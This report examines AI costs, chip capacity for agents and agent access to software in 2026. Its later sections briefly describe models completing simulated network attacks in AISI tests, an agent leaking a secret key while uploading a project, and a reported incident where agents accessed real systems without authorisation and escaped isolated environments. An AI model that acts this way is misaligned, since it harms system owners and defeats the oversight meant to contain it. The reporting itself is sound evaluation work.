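Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. Astra disproved his conjecture, which set a limit on how tightly whole numbers can be packed if every selection from them must add up to a different total.

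Repeated attempts clearly helped with three of these problems. A single attempt at problem 548 or 571 would probably have failed, and Astra had about an even chance of solving problem 1 in one attempt. But if every problem had been equally hard, the 14 successes in 192 attempts would have been spread over about a dozen problems, and Astra would almost certainly not have solved any problem six times out of six. Most of the variation in results was between problems that Astra could solve and problems that it couldn't.

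Bad luck may explain why Astra left the 56 problems unsolved, but its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 2%. At 2%, it would have had a 97% chance of solving at least one problem in those 172 attempts. An attempt that ran out of money in the main test had used about $550, so at a 2% success rate each solution would cost more than $27,000 on average. Astra may be completely unable to solve some of these problems.

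The failed attempts accidentally cost $550 rather than $300 because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and Epoch AI calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Epoch AI later disqualified a solution to problem 1 because it had cost $405. So nearly doubling the budget raised the number of problems solved from two to three.

All the attempts together solved five problems instead of two, but they cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much as one $300 attempt at every problem. That is about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the main test. These figures don't properly measure how success grows with spending, because Epoch AI spent some of the money solving the same problems again. Adamczewski and Bloom say a systematic measurement is still needed. They add that $10,000 may be a modest price for settling an important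 question in mathematics.

Some of the failures may have been in writing the proof in Lean. In May, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A larger budget might well overcome this kind of obstacle.

People or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. AI companies disclose little about how many attempts such results take, so it is hard to tell whether they come from a better model or a bigger budget. The prices companies mention can mislead for the same reason. When OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten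 Major Open Mathematics Problems*, called it a fantastic result for $2,000, but added that the failed attempts and part of the cost of developing Astra should also be counted.

### How fast is the price falling?

A task that takes too many attempts to be affordable today may be affordable next year. A hundred attempts at $300 each cost $30,000. If the price fell thirteenfold every year, they would cost about $2,300 after one year and $180 after two.

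In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published an estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that they took the cheapest model able to reach each score at each date and counted all the tokens it used. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored about 81% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, at a cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 per question.

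Other researchers find that prices fell more slowly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price fell by a factor of five to ten a year, also for a fixed level of benchmark performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token for a given level of ability fell by only about 40% a year.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
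|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reaching a given score | to 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | A token, on average, from models of a given ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4) |

Much of the gap comes from what each estimate measures. Epoch AI tracks what a customer would pay by switching to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market, including models that cost far more than they need to. Zhu also measures price per token, which misses the saving when a new model reaches the same score with half as many tokens. Epoch AI's measure includes that saving.

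But this can't be the whole explanation, because even the cheapest sufficiently capable models in Zhu's data became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper a year, depending on the ability required. The choice of level and period also matters, because costs fall fastest soon after a score is first reached. In Epoch AI's data, the cost of a newly reached score falls by 66% a quarter at first, equivalent to 75-fold a year, but by only 32% a quarter two years later, or less than fivefold a year. An estimate that gives more weight to recently reached scores will therefore find a faster decline. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, though they didn't test this.

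A temporary premium would also mean that prices fall faster than the cost of computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that, each year, better hardware cuts the cost of reaching a fixed score by a factor of about 1.3 and better algorithms cut it by a factor of about three, for a combined factor of roughly four. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar figure and calculate that a job needing $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A fourfold yearly decline is probably the safer assumption for long forecasts, since competition can remove a profit margin only once.

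None of these rates guarantees a smooth decline. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, when cheap new models appeared, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

### The price of a finished task

A company pays for finished work, and the price of finished work is much less certain. Zhu published a result on the price per completed task in August 2026 but withdrew it in November because the data couldn't show whether the price had risen or fallen. The main difficulty was that Zhu had data on how many tokens each model used per task only for the summer of 2026, and had to assume the same number for every earlier month.

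Razavi-Bench shows that the cost of reaching a given score can fall much faster than the cost of a correct answer. In June 2026 the cheapest model to score at least 90% was Claude Fable 5, which cost $79 for the whole test. By November Hy4 could do it for less than $5, a 17-fold fall in five months. Yet on questions that older models could already answer, the typical cost of a fully correct answer had fallen only from 5.2 cents to 3.9. On any given question it had risen, because answers lengthened faster than token prices fell. The large saving was on the hard questions, which only an expensive model could answer in June.

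People's time adds to the cost of using AI. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends dividing everything a company spends on a kind of task, including retries and human review, by the number of tasks that come out well. Suppose each attempt costs $1 in computing and $20 in an employee's time to check, and half of the attempts succeed. Each successful task then costs $42. Making the computing 13 times cheaper lowers this to about $40, whereas raising the success rate to 90% lowers it to about $23.

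The best models are becoming more expensive to build and use. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. The cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. A new ability therefore tends to be expensive at first, and a company with many routine tasks may do better to wait a few months for the price to fall.

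### Which failures need a better model?

Toby Ord has pointed out the burden of run-time computing, which users pay for every time they use a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, because the price of any given ability falls quickly. But it agrees with Ord that if a model can do a task with more run-time computing, buying that computing is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. It adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's tasks, that they could not have done before with any amount of run-time computing.

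This is largely because training teaches a model to use a long attempt well. A weak model given 72 hours for a proof may keep repeating itself without making progress, so the extra hours help little. This would explain why four of the five models solved no Erdős problems at $300 per problem, although they had the same tools as Astra.

Compute may still be the limit in a broader sense, since developers also need it to train better models. Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper computing to support larger training runs, which could produce abilities that no amount of spending can get from current models. But training also takes research, suitable practice tasks and a way to score them, so a customer can't get a better model just by renting more compute. Calling compute the main limit is therefore most accurate for tasks that a current model sometimes completes and a computer can check, such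 as fixing a program that has good tests.

For many office tasks, a better model would help more than extra compute, and for some, even a better model isn't enough. An agent could cheaply write a hundred recommendations for a new supplier, but the purchasing manager would still have to choose one, with no quick way to tell which was best.

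## How many AI agents could the world's chips run?

The number of chips determines how many agents can work at once on tasks that current models can already do. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the best agents at once. Running day and night, those agents would work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States. But companies will use many of the chips for other things, and an hour of an agent's work doesn't equal a fixed amount of human work.

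### Counting workers by their tokens

In October 2025 Epoch AI made a simpler estimate for OpenAI alone. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models could produce in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

It estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for roughly 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, so OpenAI could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT's volume of about 4 billion messages a day. If these averaged 4,000 tokens and other software added a quarter to the total, OpenAI was producing 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

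Epoch AI assumes that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens per working day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal the daily thinking of about 80 million workers. But this assumes that a GPT-5 token does as much work as a token of human thought. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour working day. By that measure, 19 trillion tokens would do the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people.

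Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The table shows how the number of workers depends on the two main assumptions.

| Tokens needed for a day's work | OpenAI produces 10 trillion a day | 19 trillion | 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (human thought) | 42 million | 79 million | 417 million |
| 800,000 (METR tasks, low end) | 13 million | 24 million | 125 million |
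| 8 million (METR tasks, high end) | 1.3 million | 2.4 million | 13 million |

The answer depends most on how many tokens a day's work takes, which changes it by a factor of 33, while uncertainty about OpenAI's output changes it by a factor of ten. METR's tasks are the better guide to how many tokens agents need because they involve finished work, but almost all are about software. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking about it would take.

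An older method compares chips with the brain. If a brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, OpenAI's chips could replace only about 100,000 people. But nobody knows how many calculations a brain does, so this method is even less reliable.

Whichever method is right, these workers were not free for OpenAI to use elsewhere. According to the usage figures, about four-fifths of the tokens were already going to ChatGPT users.

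### Why memory is the limit

Memory speed, rather than calculating power, usually limits how much work a chip can do when running an AI model. A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input at once and stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In the second, called decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights and the stored results from memory. This takes longer than the calculation, even though the chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is much faster than ordinary computer memory.

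Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. In theory, the calculation for one user's next token takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

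When the rack serves many users together, it can read the weights once for everybody's next token. But every user has a different conversation, so the stored results can't be shared in the same way. They take up 0.28 gigabytes for a conversation of about 8,500 tokens, so with 1,800 such users the rack has to read as much data from stored results as from weights. An agent working on a large program might have 128,000 tokens of instructions, code and past actions. Its stored results take up about 15 times as much memory, so the rack reaches that point with only 120 such agents.

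The same chips therefore produce far fewer tokens for agents than for chatbots. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that when running Kimi K2.6, these chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million a second for requests with 128,000 tokens of input. If every agent must produce at least 35 tokens a second, 500 million tokens a second is enough for at most about 14 million agents.

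Better software helps somewhat. For example, a small model can predict the next few tokens for the large model to check all at once, so the chips fetch the weights less often. Epoch AI estimates that this increases total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. New hardware may help too. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the balance between calculation and memory varies so much between kinds of agent that data centres will need a mixture of specialised chips.

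Memory also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total speed of the memory in AI chips is growing about fourfold a year, somewhat faster than their calculating power. If this continues, calculating power will eventually become the tighter limit for short requests, but memory will remain the tighter limit for longer when agents have long inputs.

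### 33 to 171 million agents

Epoch AI's newer estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), uses projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, measured in Nvidia GB300 equivalents. It multiplies that number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once, counting one continuously running session of a model as one agent. For the best models, the result is 33 to 171 million agents.

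An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. One agent can therefore work the hours of 4.2 employees, and the whole range of agents can work the hours of about 140 to 700 million employees. The United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers.

On DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which together could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. The chips could run 11 to 58 times as many agents on this model as on the best models, so the choice of model affects the estimate far more than any likely error in the number of chips.

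Nvidia measured 57.5 agents per chip on a GB300 and 1.4 on the older H200, both running DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. If Li and Bye used a figure close to 57.5, their estimate implies about 33 million chips, each running one to five agents on the best models.

A data centre can run more agents by slowing each one down, so the benchmark sets minimum speeds. Artificial Analysis, which designed the benchmark, based these on the speeds customers get, starting at 20 tokens a second. Its own staff set up the H200 for the test, and it cautions that a manufacturer's engineers might get better performance from that chip. The measured 40-fold gap between the two chips may therefore overstate the real one.

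Li and Bye count the chips that manufacturers could ship, but some of those chips will have to wait for a building and a power supply. Nvidia's results also imply that 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would need about 31 gigawatts of electricity, probably before cooling. All the world's AI chips now draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Running that many agents would therefore require roughly as much additional power as New York state uses, within a couple of years.

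### The shortage of 2026

Capacity for running agents is growing faster than peak compute, the usual measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that agent capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit compute, the number of low-precision calculations the chips could do per second, rose 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and how quickly chips exchange data, both of which matter a great deal for agents. A forecast based only on peak compute would therefore underestimate how many agents the new chips can run.

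Demand seems to be growing even faster. In May Epoch AI found that Google was processing about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, and an estimate for all companies together had grown by about as much. Capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI also calculated that if every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what Nvidia's newest chips could produce for agents with very long inputs.

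Token counts are a rough measure of demand, because a token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model. Companies can serve ten times as many tokens on 3.4 times the capacity only if some chips were idle before or the models now need less chip time per token. Both may have happened. But growth has also shifted towards agents with long inputs, the most demanding kind of use. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, August 2026), these agents now dominate the traffic on AI chips.

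Prices and rationing are better evidence of a shortage. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic lowered its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered them incentives to use Claude at other times. It also agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025, to rent one data centre and part of another. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that developers complained about rate limits and about third-party tools being blocked.

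Chipmakers can't increase supply quickly when demand rises. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

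Money may also become a limit. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The leading AI developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Once little is left to take, quadrupling their computing power every year would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

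### Who gets the chips?

Li and Bye's headline range assumes that every chip runs agents, but a few companies decide what most chips do. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of it and rent most of what they use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped American developers were using the equivalent of about 6 million H100s between them at the end of 2025. That was probably less than half of the chips in operation worldwide. Smaller developers used some of the rest, but many chips were generating images, predicting protein structures or choosing which posts to show people on Instagram rather than running language models. These uses make money too, so the chips' owners won't necessarily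 switch to agents.

Developers also need chips to create the next generation of models, which leaves fewer for customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, including training. Developers who expect large gains from better models have good reason to keep many chips for themselves.

AI companies may also want agents for their own research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million AI researchers at 50 times the speed of human thought on 6% of its compute. The prediction depended on large efficiency gains, but it shows how a company might decide that its own research was the best use of its agents.

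When Li and Bye estimated future revenue, they assumed that only 20% of the compute would serve paying customers. Applying the same share to their main estimate leaves 7 to 34 million of the best agents, which would work as many hours as about 28 to 144 million full-time workers. That is still a large workforce, but it might not work more hours than America's knowledge workers.

### Why hours are not output

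Agents write much faster than people but are no faster at many other things. In March 2026, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimated that the world's chips could support 6.8 million digital employees. When writing code and documents, they could match the output of 68 to 680 million people. They would be no faster than people, and sometimes slower, at work that requires clicking through menus in office software. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about as many tasks as people did on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, but agents typically need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

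An agent running around the clock at 35 tokens a second produces about 21 million tokens a week. If a day of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, as GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks suggests, the agent does as much in that week as 0.5 to 5 full-time employees. Li and Bye's figure of 4.2 employees, which counts only hours, is near the top of this range. Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same work, but agents also spend part of their time waiting for programs to run.

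All of these comparisons assume that the agent can do the work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee, according to its *Publications* page. Running more copies of an agent won't make up for what it can't do. This is a particular problem for the estimate of 1.9 billion agents, because cheaper models can usually do fewer tasks.

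Somebody also has to check the agents' work. If a person needs five minutes to check each hour of it, checking work equal to that of 140 million full-time workers would occupy almost 12 million people, and for 700 million workers it would occupy 58 million. Where a computer can do the checking, as with much programming, companies can use far more agents before they run out of people to supervise them.

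### Can millions of agents work together?

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that more researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. This is because discovering something a second time adds almost nothing. A bakery that doubles its ovens, flour and staff, by contrast, can make at least twice as much bread by doing the same thing twice.

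Some steps in a project have to wait for others. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, including ten days of steps that must be done in order. Ten agents who split the other 90 days of work evenly would finish in 19 days. A thousand agents would need just over ten days, and a million would be barely faster. In AI research, an experiment may have to run for days before anyone knows what to try next. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each experiment finishes sooner only if the chips or methods become faster.

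Researchers also have to coordinate. A million agents need to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and divide their effort sensibly among promising ideas. Copies of one model are bad at this because they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

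Trammell acknowledges that AI has advantages here too. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge as the others, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Developers may also learn to make the copies think more differently from one another than people do. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could greatly increase the number who can usefully work together, but that there will still be a limit at any given time. Better tools can raise that limit. For instance, an accurate simulation of a factory would let engineers test many improvements at once instead of one after another on the real production line.

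Long-run progress depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, they won't hold back progress. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress will still accelerate, though less sharply. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research may make technology advance faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

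Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these is right. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. There is little evidence so far, and it is mixed. Copies of Claude translated Bun quickly by splitting up the work, but delegation didn't help agents with open mathematical conjectures.

His argument matters much less for routine work. Ten thousand agents can check ten thousand invoices without communicating, so doubling the number of agents doubles the output, as long as there are enough invoices.

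### Which tasks get done?

If the best agents stay scarce, companies will have to choose what to use them for. If 20% of the chips served customers, and knowledge workers in the United States got all the top agents, there would be one for every 3 to 15 of those workers. The same chips could run about 380 million DeepSeek agents, nearly four for each worker. So the chips could support very wide use of AI for tasks a cheap model can do, but they couldn't run the best model for everyone who might want it.

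Epoch AI expects the largest models to go to the most productive uses, such as programming, while everyday users switch to smaller ones. A bank could afford a top agent to look for security flaws in its software, but a charity might use a cheap one to do its accounts. The charity may soon get a better one, since small models have been catching up quickly with earlier large ones. But access to the newest models would still be rationed, and the tasks that only they can do matter most to the claim that AI could soon do nearly anything.

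Li and Bye also consider the opposite outcome, in which companies build more capacity than customers will pay for. At current prices, serving customers with 20% of the compute would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices will probably fall, so customers could use much more AI without spending that much. Still, a surplus in 2028 could follow a shortage in 2026. Chips would then sit idle because companies couldn't find enough work that the agents did well, even though plenty of other work remained.

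## How far does access to software and cyber tools extend what AI can do?

An agent needs access to a company's software to do the company's work. Better access helps a lot, but in 2026 tests that gave agents the programs, logins and files they needed, the best agents still fully completed fewer than half of the long office tasks. People also don't fully control what an agent can access, because AI is now good enough at finding software weaknesses to get into some systems without permission.

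### Four layers of access

At the end of each month, a company's accountants close the books. They check that the ledger matches the bank's records, estimate the cost of bills that haven't arrived yet, correct mistakes, and explain why spending differed from the budget. An AI agent needs four kinds of access to take over this job.

| Layer | What the agent needs for the monthly close | Who usually provides it |
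|---|---|---|
| Interface | A way to operate the accounting program and the bank's website | Software companies |
| Credentials and permissions | Logins that let it read statements and enter transactions | The bank and the company's IT staff |
| Private data and unwritten context | Invoices, contracts, and whatever a manager agreed by phone | Colleagues, clients and suppliers |
| Authority | The right to post final entries, pay bills and sign the accounts | Owners and managers |

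The interface is usually the easiest part of giving an AI agent access to software. Many accounting programs have an application programming interface (API), through which other software can send them commands. An agent can also type instructions at a command line, or look at the screen and use the mouse as a person would. Working through the screen is slower, but it lets the agent use old programs and websites that have no API. An agent that programs well can sometimes build a missing connection itself, for example by writing a script that converts bank statements into a file the accounting program can read.

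An AI agent's login may let it read a ledger but not edit it. The agent can then detect that an invoice is missing, but a person has to enter it.

Even an agent with full permissions may lack information. Suppose a firm's ledger shows that a client owes $9,000, but a partner told the client by phone that the firm would waive $2,000. Unless the agent asks or the partner mentions it, the accounts will overstate what the client owes by $2,000.

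Software settings partly determine what an AI agent is allowed to do. SAP, which sells accounting systems to large companies, lets customers choose how much each AI agent that helps close the books may do alone, including whether it can post entries or only analyse them. Managers have to answer for the accounts, so many will want to approve the entries. Approval takes minutes if the agent is nearly always right, but much longer if someone has to redo the work to check it.

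### Closing the books with full access

In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do accounting work when they have all the access they need. They created ten fictional companies, each at the end of a month, and gave the agents the necessary files and 91 tools, including accounting software, email and spreadsheets. Experienced accountants wrote 160 tasks, each with an average of about 14 criteria for a correct answer.

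One of the companies in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* is a Philadelphia law firm with 90 files, including bank statements, payroll records and lawyers' hours. In one task, the agent has to check whether the firm correctly recorded the costs it had paid on behalf of clients. The agent must choose which files and method to use.

In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. Models completed whole tasks correctly much less often. When each model tried every task eight times, none solved more than 21.5% of the tasks even once, or more than 2.6% all eight times. The last figure matters most for a job that has to be done every month.

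By late November the best agent met 71.5% of the criteria, but on a version of the benchmark with only 100 tasks, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, still concludes that agents can't reliably close the books.

More compute or a better harness would not have fixed most of these failures. Benchek and colleagues examined low-scoring attempts by the three best models and attributed 59 to 79% of the failures to faulty reasoning. Only about a quarter were failures to find information or follow instructions. Raising the budget from $1 to $50 per task helped only the models that had been running out of tokens, and a harness designed for accounting raised the average score by 1.2 percentage points.

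Checking the results is also harder in a real company. An AI judge agreed with human experts on 97% of the criteria, but it had a list of what each answer should contain. A company closing this month's books has no such list, because someone would first have to work out the right answers.

Small mistakes can also carry over into later months. In 2025, Penrose Labs had AI models keep the books of a real software company for a year. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the human accountants' after the first month, but later differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Today's models are much better, but the APEX tasks each cover a single month, so they don't test whether this problem remains.

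### Working through the screen

Agents are now very good at short tasks on a computer. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows a top score of 90.2% in August on an updated version of OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. Agents do much worse on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in June. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Most of them involve several programs or websites.

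In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old website. It reads the company's instructions, works out the correct amount from messy receipts, and looks for matching payments in an email account and at a bank. It also needs employee details that appear only in an earlier claim. While it works, an email arrives that changes what it has to do. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about it before submitting.

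The best agent in June, running on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Agents could usually click the right buttons and write the code they needed. But they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort fixing mistakes.

The benchmark reports a full completion score and a partial score. Epoch AI explains that an agent gets credit for full completion only if it passes every checkpoint in a task, and tasks have about 27 on average. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints the agent passes. An agent that fills in an expense claim but enters the wrong amount may earn most of the partial credit, although the company would reject the claim. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%.

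Many of the higher scores companies have announced since June are partial scores. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took nearly twice as long. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, notes that both scores come from a subset of the tasks. Other systems with partial scores of 68 to 73% fully completed only 28 to 39% of tasks, so Astra probably fully completed well under half.

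| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's designers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, on modified tasks | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on a subset | not published | 72.6% |

The first three rows are the most comparable. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard has a second, higher result for Claude Opus 5, with 44.3% of tasks fully completed. The designers changed the tasks and grading in August, which may explain the difference. Full completion has therefore risen by at least half since June, and may have slightly more than doubled.

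In June, the benchmark's designers argued that progress would depend less on larger models or longer budgets than on better memory and error correction. Claude Opus 5 came out about a month later and did considerably better on the same kind of task, which partly answers their argument. It also did better with more compute, completing 31 to 44% of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting, compared with only 19 to 22% at its lowest.

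In June it was often cheaper to hire a person. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per completed task, not counting the cost of checking which attempts had succeeded. Simular, a company that helped develop the benchmark, has since reported that its own agent completed 28% of the tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. If an independent test confirmed this, price would no longer be much of an obstacle for work that takes a person an hour or two, but the user would still have to find and redo the 72% of tasks that the agent failed.

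An agent can also do damage while completing a task. In one test, an agent uploaded a software project as instructed but published a secret access key along with it. Companies therefore have good reason to limit an agent's permissions even when it is good at the job.

### Access that nobody granted

An agent that can find and exploit weaknesses in software may be able to reach accounts or data that nobody gave it permission to use. Its access therefore depends partly on its own capability. A barrier that stopped one model may not stop a better one, so it limits AI only while its security is strong enough to resist the newest models.

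The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI can attack simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In results AISI published in May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in the simulation The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts is a small sample, so Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the results don't establish that it was better than GPT-5.5.

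These simulations are easier to attack than a well-defended company. They have no staff or software to stop the intruder, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm, so it can try again after a failure. In a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders and make later attempts much harder.

Cyber ability has nevertheless improved quickly. AISI says that before April 2025 no model could complete its expert-level tasks, which test individual skills in isolation. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results from a newer test based on real systems, which Irregular carried out with OpenAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed more than 60% of them, so plenty of software remained secure against it.

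Agents also accessed real systems without authorisation in 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that one incident showed isolated computing environments were not enough to contain highly capable models.

Breaking into a system gives an agent only some of the access it needs for ordinary work. It may get credentials and private data, but it won't learn what a partner told a client on the phone if nobody wrote it down. It also doesn't gain the right to sign a contract or approve the accounts. It might be able to send a payment, but the company could dispute it and call the police. Cyber ability therefore greatly increases what an agent could steal or disrupt, but adds much less to the useful work it could do for an employer.

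The same ability is useful when a company asks an agent to look for weaknesses in the company's software. The company can give the agent access and authorization, but the agent's developer must also allow the work.

### Who may use the strongest models?

Developers restrict who can use their models' cyber abilities, even when almost anyone can use the same models for other work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) described the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need the model's abilities in those fields for legitimate work can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

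OpenAI has a similar system called Trusted Access for Cyber. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes three levels of access in May 2026. The public model had the usual restrictions, a middle level allowed more defensive work, and the top level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, refused the least. Individuals at the top level had to use a phishing-resistant login. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the top version wasn't meant to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5 and was mainly trained to be more permissive.

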